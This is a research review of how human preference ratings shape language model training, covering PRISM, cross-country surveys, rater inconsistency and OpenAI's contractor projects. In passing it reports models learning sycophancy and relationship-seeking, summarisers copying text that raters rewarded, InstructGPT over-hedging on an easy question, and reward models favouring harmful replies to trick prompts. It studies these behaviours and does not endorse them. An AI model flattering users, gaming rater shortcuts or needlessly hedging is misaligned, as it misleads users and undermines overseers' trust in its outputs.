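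These results don't show that people want nearly the same thing, because the personal component had only a few conversations per person to learn from. Personalisation might help more with a better method or more data. Part of the pooled gain also came from habits that raters share. Both trained models wrote longer replies, and on a ten-point scale they scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for seeking a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues worry about the traits' effects over time.

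Among models given a written description of the person, those given only demographics were rated lowest. Their average rating was 52, compared with 59 for models given a fuller summary of the person's preferences and 65 for the model with the personal component. Much of the gap came from their shorter replies, so the lower rating doesn't show that the demographic information itself misled them.

Kirk and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to play each participant, using the person's demographics, stated wishes and values. It read the same four conversations as the participant and chose the same favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own scores and rankings, given minutes apart, agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The detailed profile therefore helped somewhat, but GPT-4o still often failed to predict the person's choice.

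### Differences within five countries

Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta used far larger samples to compare countries in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). They surveyed 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and each sample was nationally representative on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel ideas or a wedding toast, and picked one of four replies to each.

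Most of the sets of replies varied along one of two dimensions that political scientists have used to compare cultures. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. The researchers scored each choice as 0 for a reply at one end of the dimension, 0.5 for a balanced reply and 1 for a reply at the other end, then averaged each person's scores.

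The five countries did not differ significantly on these dimensions, but people within each country varied widely. With 3,000 people per country, a large difference between national averages would very likely have shown up. But the finding applies to everyday requests, and countries may differ more on abortion or religion.

The spread within countries probably overstates how much people's values differ, because each person's average comes from only a few choices. If the prompts divided evenly, each person saw about seven on each dimension, and the main analysis dropped any on which they chose the model's default reply. If people with no preference picked at random among the other three replies on seven prompts, about a quarter of them would still average below 0.3 or above 0.7. Some of the variation between individuals must therefore be chance, which largely cancels out in an average of 3,000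 people. The survey is better evidence that countries were similar than that individuals had stable, conflicting values.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues also gave the requests to 21 language models. The models' English replies nearly always leaned secular and towards self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. Raters can only choose among the replies they see, so this limits what they can teach a model. When a model wrote four replies independently, the set included a traditional one in 15% of cases and a survival-oriented one in 30%. Asking a model to write four replies that represented diverse values raised those figures to 60% and 53%.

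The researchers tested how this affects training by having GPT-4o label replies to PRISM's prompts according to one chosen value, such as tradition, and then training models on the labels. With PRISM's original replies, the trained models reflected that value more than before little more often than chance. With the deliberately varied replies, most training methods succeeded 70% to 90% of the time. Models therefore learned far more from the same judge and standard when the replies differed on the chosen value.

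They used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the rater's explanation of their choice. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare different people's choices between the same replies. The raters went through a training phase and attention checks, but the dataset was meant to record their own preferences.

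### What one reward model does with a divided population

As in the example of the panicking user, a 60/40 split produces a reward gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 whether every rater is unsure or two groups firmly disagree. The gap also doesn't reflect how much people care. It is the same whether the 60% care deeply and the rest hardly mind, or the reverse.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how this can hurt a minority. Its example is a chatbot for American students applying to college, most of whom come from well-off families. Some replies mention the Pell Grant, which is government aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of raters find this information a small nuisance and lose 1 unit of benefit each, while the other 20% gain 20 units each. Mentioning the grant then brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But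 80% of the choices favor the reply without it, so that reply's reward is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. They also point out that giving less weight to strong preferences has the advantage of preventing a small group with extreme demands from dominating the result.

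As the checklist example showed, a third reply can make the fit go against a majority. Sometimes the winner is a compromise. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Reply A offers secular comfort, C offers religious comfort and B offers some of each. Of the raters, 55% rank them A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. The last column adds up each reply's shares to give its Borda score:

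| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (secular) | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B (mixed) | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C (religious) | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, yet B ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the usual fit produces this order, under much the same ideal conditions that Halpern and colleagues assume. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to this example gives B a reward 0.53 higher than A's. The model predicts that 63% of people would choose B over A, although 55% chose A.

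Whether this is a bad result depends on what the developer wants. Everyone ranks B first or second, while 45% of people rank A last, so B is a reasonable compromise. But B wins only because C is among the options. Language models seldom write a traditional reply unless someone asks for one, so the set of replies they produce could decide which reply wins.

The 55% could also make A win by misreporting their preferences. If they claimed to rank the replies A, C, B, the Borda scores would become 1.10 for A, 0.90 for B and 1.00 for C. Paid raters seldom know enough about the other raters or the training method to try this, but an organised group giving feedback on a public chatbot might.

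The same blending happens when raters follow different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the Anthropic data and tested them with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness choices preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, and the one trained on harmlessness choices did so 4% of the time. The model trained on both did so 25% of the time. It had no record of which instruction lay behind a given choice, so it treated the two kinds of label as disagreement about a single standard. (They propose keeping such disagreement visible by having the model predict a range of scores.)

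Trained reward models also differ in how well they match public opinion. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score the possible answers to questions on which people disagree, converted the scores into shares, and compared these with the share of people who gave each answer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 for PRISM participants as a whole. The match depended more on the choice of reward model than on the demographic group.

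On questions from US opinion polls, groups ranked in a fairly similar order by how closely they matched each reward model, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. The differences in rank were highly significant, but consistent differences in rank can reflect small gaps between groups. The comparison also doesn't show that the models' raters caused the pattern, because a reward model inherits tendencies from the language model it started as.

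The match figures also need care because they depend on the scale of a model's rewards. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number changes the shares but not the ranking of the answers. A model that gives every answer nearly the same reward produces nearly equal shares, which may look close to those of a divided public even though the model has learned little about what anyone thinks.

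## The same rater asked twice: repeat ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

PRISM shows that people reward different things, but we can't tell from a single score whether the person would give it again. Two raters who disagree may hold firm, opposite views, or both may be close to guessing. Asking each of them a second time helps to distinguish these cases, although even someone with a real preference won't always repeat their choice. Someone who picks the warm reply 75% of the time will make the same choice twice with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, compared with 0.5 for someone who tosses a coin.

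In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing datasets for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. They argue that researchers have worked hard on how to combine people's choices but have hardly asked whether those choices express preferences at all.

### Finding repeats in data that had none planned

The researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how similar two lists were on a scale where 1 means identical. They kept pairs rated by the same person if the similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

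The PRISM figure combines ratings of identical replies with ratings of different replies, which people may score differently for good reasons. Nearly all of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies. The paper doesn't report how many of the 683 pairs had identical replies, so readers can't calculate how often people contradicted themselves about the same reply.

A check in the appendix makes the figure harder to interpret. At the same similarity cut-off, it counts 43,933 PRISM pairs instead of 683, and 55% of them are inconsistent. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The check may have matched prompts without matching replies. Participants saw up to four replies to each opening message, which makes up to six pairs per conversation and about 48,000 in all. Different scores within those pairs would show preferences between replies, not inconsistency. The paper also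 states that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, which fits the larger count better than the smaller one.

### A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

The 44 identical exchanges mentioned earlier are among the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs. One participant wrote "Hello", the model offered to help, and the participant scored that exchange 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 89 and 15 to an accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache.

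Some of these ratings may have come from a single screen, though Ghafouri and colleagues treat them as ratings from separate occasions. The two replies at each later turn came from the same model, which can easily produce "You're welcome" twice. Someone who sees two identical replies might score one higher to pick a winner. Kirk and colleagues report that the whole PRISM task took 70 minutes on average, including the survey, so these pairs are weak evidence of whether preferences last from one day to the next.

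### Four types of response

The idea that people give answers without having opinions comes from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political questions were only weakly related from one interview to the next. He concluded that many of them had no stable opinion and answered anyway. Later researchers suggested that people do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and found that answers change a great deal when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

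In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem: people often build a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations come to mind, so the form of the question can affect the answer. In experiments on gambling, people chose one bet over another and then put a higher value on the one they had turned down. Something similar may have happened with Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters, whose choices often didn't match their separate scores.

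Ghafouri and colleagues turned this research into four types and sorted the 44 cases into them:

| Type | What the rater is doing | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without any preference | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | Forming a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
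| Measurement artifact | Misreading the reply or the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | Expressing a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

The researchers classified the cases themselves, and the appendix reports no check of whether two people would classify them alike. They considered the subject, the quality of the reply, the pattern of the scores, whether criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. That result largely follows from their method, because they had already decided that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting.

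No participant explained their scores. A careless drag of the slider could account equally well for the greeting and the 47, yet they are classified as different types. The single genuine preference is also not evidence of how rare genuine preferences are, because the sample included only inconsistent scores and so excluded stable preferences.

### The same request in different words

For PluriHarms, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI model was, from 0 to 100, and nobody scored the same request twice. They gave an example for each end of the scale (a question about the weather and one about trafficking children) and told people to place everything else according to their own values.

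Ghafouri and colleagues therefore relied on seven pairs of similar requests. One researcher judged that three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and that in the other four one request was worse, for example because it concerned younger children. The researchers expected raters to score the worse request higher, but the count of 240 inconsistent pairs includes ratings that did so. Based on the breakdown in the appendix, about 106 of the 240 were large differences in the expected direction, and only 31 were large differences in the opposite direction.

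The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. In 17% of comparisons, the rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to one request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. The average scores for the two wordings were 79.6 and 64.7. More raters would not remove that gap, because it is a shift in the group's average, and a model trained on the scores could learn to react to the wording. (Some raters may have seen a real difference, since only one version mentions ignoring alarms.)

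Two questions about finding weaknesses in an app produced large swings in 22% of raters, almost as many as the 24% for the reactor. But the averages for the app questions were close, at 48.2 and 49.3, because the swings went in both directions and cancelled out.

### Does removing inconsistent raters improve the labels?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that less consistent raters were more permissive, scoring requests 13.2 points lower on average, and that filtering them out changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. For this analysis they used a new measure of inconsistency: the variance of a person's scores within one theme, such as privacy, divided by the variance expected from the same number of that person's scores picked at random. A low ratio counts as consistent.

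The ratio measures how widely someone spreads their scores within a theme, not whether they would give the same scores again. Suppose two people each score five requests about weapons and five about other subjects, and both give the other subjects 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. One gives the weapons requests 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, while the other gives them 0, 10, 50, 90 and 100. Their ratios are about 0.03 and 1.5, so the person who separates harmless questions about weapons from dangerous ones counts as inconsistent. That person also has a lower average score, and so appears more permissive. Li and colleagues chose requests that range from harmless to dangerous, so some of the link between inconsistency and permissiveness may come from the measure itself.

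The published figure of 18.6% also needs correcting. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called a request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, but only the 11.3% measures the effect of filtering out the less consistent raters. The paper gives no comparison with a random half.

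Neither percentage shows that the filtered labels are better, because removing people who give low scores raises the average and pushes some requests past 50 even if those people were right. Showing an improvement would require an independent standard of harm or a reward model that performs better after the filtering. Ghafouri and colleagues say the effect on reward models is still an open question. If the raters they removed were simply more permissive, filtering removed a disagreement about values as if it were noise.

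### Thresholds, inattention and noise models

The 15-point threshold is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a person's paired scores. If those differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation however steady the raters are, so a figure like 36% is not surprising. A second limit in the appendix, two standard deviations calculated separately for each person, still marks 15% of a larger set of PluriHarms pairs as inconsistent, when a bell curve would give about 5%. Large differences are therefore more common than ordinary random variation would produce, although some of those pairs contain requests that differ in substance. A better limit, which the paper recommends, would be based on how much attentive raters vary on clear-cut items.

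The main limitation of the sample is that the 673 comparisons, made by a hundred raters, cover only seven pairs of requests. Results from a few topics may not carry over to others. A supplementary survey on wording had 15 participants.

Inattention is harder to rule out as a cause. Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, but they give no figures. If carelessness explains most of the inconsistency, shorter sessions may reduce it more than any theory of preferences would.

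Another objection is that a better statistical model could absorb the inconsistency. A developer could give each rater a reliability k:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(rA − rB)))

A rater with k near 0 chooses almost at random, so their choices would have little effect on training, and nobody would have to decide whether they had an attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the inconsistency leans towards permissiveness, which ordinary noise would not do. That argument depends on their doubtful ratio, and a rater who consistently scores low would lower the scores of both replies, which wouldn't affect the choice between them. The reactor example is a stronger answer, because many raters changed their ratings in the same direction when the wording changed, and a reliability score for each rater cannot show which wording led to better judgement.

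### Tests with planned repeats

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of the kind PRISM lacks. Ten people compared pairs of replies and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). This is roughly the rate expected if each person had a favourite in each pair and chose it 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), though that calculation ignores the option to answer "about the same". People repeated 17 of the 29 choices they had first marked "slightly better" (59%), compared with 34 of the other 46 (74%). Ten people are too few to establish the rates, but the difference is a reason to be wary of training that treats weak and strong preferences alike.

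Raters can also be consistent individually and still disagree with each other. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people how similar two replies were, not which they preferred. When the researchers showed some pairs again after a long delay, in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. Yet raters agreed little on similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33. One point is a wide margin on such a short scale, but the results are consistent with each rater applying their own idea of similarity.

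### What calibration can and cannot supply

The same thing can happen with "helpful". One rater may take it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each may apply their meaning consistently. Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance. Consistency checks can't detect it because both raters pass, so researchers have to interview raters about how they understood the word, or test whether groups respond differently to particular items.

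Calibration is well suited to this problem because a written standard can specify which meaning applies, and anchor examples can show it in use. Calibration can also make a constructed preference more consistent by setting which consideration raters put first, though whoever wrote the standard has then chosen that priority.

Calibration can't supply a preference that a rater doesn't have. A calibration session could teach everyone to give a polite greeting 80 points. Raters would then agree with each other and with their own earlier scores, but the 80 would reflect the rule they had learned. That is fine if the developer wants raters to apply a rule, but misleading if they present the scores as what people want. To measure what people want, it would be better to offer "no preference" as an answer or to leave greetings out.

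Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the two ratings. At 5%, this adds only $250 to a $5,000 job. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but even 20 give only a rough estimate of consistency. A rater who would repeat 80% of their choices in the long run could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95% on 20 repeats, so this evidence alone is too weak to justify dismissing someone.

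### Tired and strained raters

Repeating a question within the same session won't reveal anything that affects a rater all day or all month. One such effect is ordinary fatigue, which may explain the falling agreement on the Setswana sentiment labels. Carelessness from fatigue mostly adds noise, but strain shared by many raters could push their choices in one direction.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose an audit for this in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They hypothesize that people who work for long periods with distressing material come to prefer replies that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing such a reply by δ, the overall probability rises by fδ. With f at 0.2 and δ at 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the supportive reply's reward becomes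 0.12 higher than the alternative's. At the training strength used earlier (β = 10), the odds of the model giving that reply become about 3.3 times as high. Recruiting more raters who work under the same conditions would not remove the effect.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose those values for illustration. They measured no rater's state and analysed no preference labels, and most of the evidence they cite on psychological strain comes from content moderation. Of their five predictions, the one directly about raters is that exposure increases the preference for unconditional support, and testing it requires records that only companies hold. Their planned pilot would test whether they can measure emotional style in replies from three versions of an open model, Tulu 3. They acknowledge that even a clear result would not show that strained raters had caused it. They suggest controlled studies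 that compare the same kind of ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review because they could distress participants.

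## OpenAI's rating projects, 2019 to 2026: contractors trained to a set standard

OpenAI has wanted its raters to apply its own standard for a good reply, whereas Anthropic's 2022 raters mostly decided for themselves what made a reply helpful. Since 2019, OpenAI has tried worked examples, personal feedback, entrance tests and increasingly specific rules. Its early papers report how often raters agreed with the researchers and how often the researchers agreed with each other, which allows a rough estimate of what the extra effort achieved.

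### 2019: raters who liked copying

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used people's choices to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four writing tasks. Two were to continue a passage of fiction, one in a happy style and the other in a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. For each item, a rater picked the best of four texts.

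OpenAI hired the raters through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. OpenAI explained the task with a few lines of instructions and about 100 example comparisons that the researchers had made. According to the instructions, a good summary of a Reddit post was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the post.

After training on 60,000 labels, the summarising models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. A program that just repeated the first three sentences did even better, beating the human-written summaries for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles.

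The researchers told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalise copying, and copied sentences are usually true. In a check of 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying models' summaries were accurate for 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for models trained on human-written summaries. The raters' preference for copied text therefore came partly from following incomplete instructions. But Ziegler and colleagues did not think accuracy could explain why raters preferred copied text so strongly to human-written summaries. They concluded that raters were not judging the quality the researchers had in mind, and suggested that some mainly checked for copying because it was quick.

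Raters reliably passed on a clear rule through their labels. Under the instructions for the happy style, raters were to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. When a programming error reversed the reward during one training run, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text.

Scale's quality checks may have contributed to the mismatch on summaries. The company taught the task to a few trusted raters, collected items on which several of them agreed, mixed those items into the freelancers' work as gold labels, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. This process would have kept freelancers who shared the trusted raters' misunderstanding of a good summary and could have removed some who shared the researchers' view. Scale only sometimes checked quality against the researchers' own labels. The models also trained on new labels as they arrived, so a poor rater's work could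 enter training before anyone noticed.

Afterwards, two researchers labelled 100 items from each of two tasks that several raters had already judged. On Reddit summaries, raters agreed with each other 46% of the time but with a researcher only 38% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. This is what one would expect if the raters had a partly shared standard of their own, but the margin of error on the 38% is five points, and the happy-style task showed the opposite pattern. (The paper's main text gives 46% as the agreement between raters and researchers on Reddit summaries. The figures here follow the fuller breakdown in its appendix.)

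### 2020: closer training and monitoring

Much of the same team tried again a year later in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which defined a good summary as one the researchers themselves judged good. They had too little time to make all the comparisons, so they hired raters to stand in for them.

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a small number of raters. They then wrote instructions for a larger group. New raters went through paid training, during which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

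During the main work, other raters also labelled 10% to 20% of each rater's items, and the researchers could show raters where they had disagreed. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room or during office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements with a researcher by video call. They were paid by the hour regardless of how many comparisons they completed, which reduced the incentive to use quick checks. The researchers dismissed the weakest raters. They also collected labels in large batches, which left more time to find problems.

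Raters also had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. Someone who has read the post can easily fill the gaps in a vague summary without noticing.

The written standard listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: how well the summary represented the post, clarity, accuracy, whether it served the same purpose as the post, brevity and style. It gave no formula for weighing them against each other and said raters would learn to do this "through practice and feedback". Raters therefore learned this weighing, the hardest part of the standard, from the researchers' choices.

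### How much agreement improved

The 2019 raters chose from four texts and the 2020 raters from two, so their raw agreement rates aren't comparable. The table corrects these rates for chance as kappa does, assuming every option was equally likely.

| Reddit summaries | Raters with researchers | Researchers with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, best of four | 38% (corrected: 0.17) | 61% (corrected: 0.48) |
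| Stiennon and colleagues, better of two | 77% (corrected: 0.54) | 73% (corrected: 0.46) |

The researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, which suggests the comparisons were similarly hard. After correction, the raters' agreement with the researchers roughly tripled. The correction is rough, and the 2020 figures leave out comparisons on which someone had no preference. The 77% also comes from one subset of pairs. For all the training data, Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73%, or 0.46 after correction, which is still a large improvement. Even if the earlier figure was 46%, as the main text of the 2019 paper says, its corrected value would be only 0.28.

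In 2020, raters seem to have agreed with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed with each other, but the difference is within the margin of error. The raters had little room to improve on this measure, because nobody can consistently match a group whose members disagree on about a quarter of the pairs. The researchers reached about 95% agreement only on comparisons they had discussed with each other.

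Some of the remaining disagreement behaved like noise. On pairs that several people had judged, taking the most common answer from three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

The 2019 raters may have been right about the news summaries. In the 2020 project, trained raters still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked these ratings by hand. On Reddit posts, simple copying did badly in 2020, although the researchers had also filtered out many of the weaker human-written summaries.

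Despite better labels, the larger of the two main reward models learned a bias towards longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by making it shorter, human raters preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

### InstructGPT: a standard for almost any request

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors judged replies for the project, a broader task than judging summaries because the replies covered almost anything OpenAI's customers asked for. Some requests were sensitive or controversial, so the researchers tested candidates before hiring them.

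OpenAI's researchers compared candidates' decisions with their own on two tasks, flagging sensitive text and ranking replies, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement on each. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored out of seven, with a soft cut-off of six. They also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers then chose candidates subjectively, based on all four results.

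The contractors received training and detailed instructions, and they could raise hard cases with the researchers in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small partly to make this contact easier. They revised the instructions as they better understood what they wanted to measure, and when the wording was confusing or inconsistent. At one stage they asked raters whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether a reply denigrated a protected group or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Raters can answer these more consistently, but the questions cover only part of what "harmful" means.

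The instructions also ranked the main values. When labelling training data, raters had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first. Raters could still favour a much more helpful reply if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes areas such as medical advice.

Of the two replies about coming off a sleeping medicine, raters following the training instructions would probably choose the full schedule with doses because it is more helpful, while raters following the evaluation instructions would probably choose the cautious reply because the question is medical. The two raters who weighted information and caution differently could therefore agree in each round and reverse their labels between rounds, without either changing their mind about what matters. Ouyang and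 colleagues write that they cared about the evaluation priorities, but that applying them in training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse. The training labels therefore recorded a priority that the researchers did not ultimately hold.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) acknowledges that the standard was the researchers' own: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". This was because the researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions in a chat room. The contractors' own preferences and the customers' choice of prompts also influenced the result, and the paper does not claim that any of these groups is the right source of values.

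Raters who follow the same instruction can also make the same mistake. InstructGPT's answer to a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed was that nobody could predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the model hedged so much partly because they had told raters to reward replies that admitted uncertainty. They did not test this by training a model without the instruction, but if they are right, raters could have agreed perfectly and still taught the model to avoid an easy question.

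### What selection does that training does not

Training can increase agreement between raters by changing how they judge. Choosing which raters to keep also increases agreement, but those who remain may give exactly the same answers as before.

Suppose ten candidates judge 100 pairs of replies. They all agree on 70 pairs. On the other 30, which involve a choice between caution and information, seven candidates always pick the cautious reply and three always pick the informative one. On average, two candidates agree on 86 pairs. The researchers prefer caution, so the seven match them on all 100 pairs and the three match them on 70. If the researchers keep only candidates who match them on at least 75% of pairs, they drop the three, and agreement among the remaining raters rises to 100%.

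If the researchers had preferred information, the same cut-off would have removed the seven, and agreement would again have risen to 100%, but with the opposite label on all 30 contested pairs. Training the dissenters to follow the researchers' rule would also have produced 100% agreement. Readers can't tell from the final agreement rate which of these happened.

A cut-off also removes careless people, which is a good reason to use one. Someone who answers at random matches the researchers on about 50 of the 100 pairs. As with the Setswana labels, the pattern of mismatches can help separate carelessness from dissent, since a careless person's mismatches are scattered and a dissenter's fall on one kind of pair. In OpenAI's test of sensitive-text flagging, "sensitive" covered anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political and judgemental text. Careful people can easily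 differ about what does so, and the test may have removed some who had a different threshold for offence.

The cut-off was also strict for such subjective work. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of summary comparisons. If they agreed about as often on InstructGPT's ranking test, some of them might have failed it.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without screening them, which allows a rough check on what screening achieved. The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time and the unscreened raters 77.3%, so screening didn't produce unusually high agreement. It may still have found people who were better at recognising offensive or harmful text, which was its main purpose. The two groups may also have judged pairs of different difficulty, which strongly affects agreement. In the 2020 project, raters'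 agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest.

The unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it started from, about as often as the screened ones did. Reward models trained on four fifths of the screened raters predicted those raters' choices 72.4% of the time and the other screened raters' choices nearly as often, at 69.6%. These results show that the standard was not peculiar to a few individuals. They are weaker evidence about the public, because the screened and unscreened raters came from the same vendors and everyone in the reward model comparison had passed the same test.

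Stiennon and colleagues both trained and selected their raters, so it's unclear how much each step contributed to their 77%. To separate the two, a developer would have to test every rater, including those who later left, on new items before and after training. The risk of dismissal may also affect the raters who stay, since anyone who wants to keep the job has a reason to predict the researchers' choice instead of reporting their own.

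When Stiennon and colleagues left out raters with lower agreement, the reward model did not improve. Keeping low-confidence labels was also better than discarding them, although they were less useful than confident ones. A rater who matches the researchers 65% of the time still provides some information about the researchers' standard, and removing that rater leaves the model with fewer examples.

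Stiennon and colleagues warn against applying their approach to every task. They think it is fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary, but where people may disagree about how a model should behave, they write that researchers' labels are probably not a suitable gold standard. For those tasks, they say developers should hire raters from the groups the technology affects and involve them in defining good behaviour.

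### Rules that leave little to judge

In its safety work, OpenAI tried to leave less to raters' judgement. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) explains that consistent safety labels require rules specific enough for different raters to reach the same judgement. In its simplified example, raters use a scale of 1 to 7 to score replies to a request that the model should firmly refuse. A reply that briefly apologises and says the model can't help earns 7. The rater subtracts a point for each undesirable quality, such as judgemental language, and gives 1 to any refusal that contains forbidden content.

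A refusal that apologises briefly but also scolds the user therefore scores 6. Two raters may still disagree about whether a phrase is scolding. But a rater who finds the standard apology cold, or who thinks the request deserves an answer, cannot record that in the score, because the people who wrote the rule have already settled those questions.

A language model can also apply instructions this explicit, and the OpenAI researchers noted that such rules suit a model that has seen a few worked examples. They built a safety reward from features of this kind and combined it with a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

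### Project Lily

OpenAI still pays hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' conversations and to rate and criticise the replies, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media report from September 2026 based on leaked documents and real prompts. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* reports that Mercor organises OpenAI's contractors through the recruitment firm Crossing Hurdles, and that the documents do not name the model being trained.

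According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a reviewer summarises what the user was trying to do in each conversation, then criticises several versions of the reply and scores them from 1 to 7. Reviewers also see a summary of the user's past interactions. InstructGPT's raters had to guess what the user wanted from the prompt alone, so this context should reduce disagreements caused by misreading the request. It also exposes more of the user's private life. OpenAI removes names and other identifying details first, but acknowledges that its filter can miss some.

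Reviewers check whether a reply answers the question and whether it flatters the user, sounds patronising or contains too many emojis or stock AI phrases. They also check for false claims to human experience. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may say that it found some information, but it may not speak "as a chef" or claim to know what something is like. Reviewers flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, so a high score is weak evidence that a reply is true.

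Raters can probably apply the rule about human experience almost as mechanically as the rule about refusals, but whether a reply is patronising depends more on the reader. The rule against flattery tells raters to mark down something people often like, so their labels record OpenAI's standard rather than what users enjoy. PRISM participants preferred models trained on their ratings even though those models were more sycophantic. OpenAI has a strong reason to override that preference, because several lawsuits partly blame users' suicides on its overly flattering GPT-4o model.

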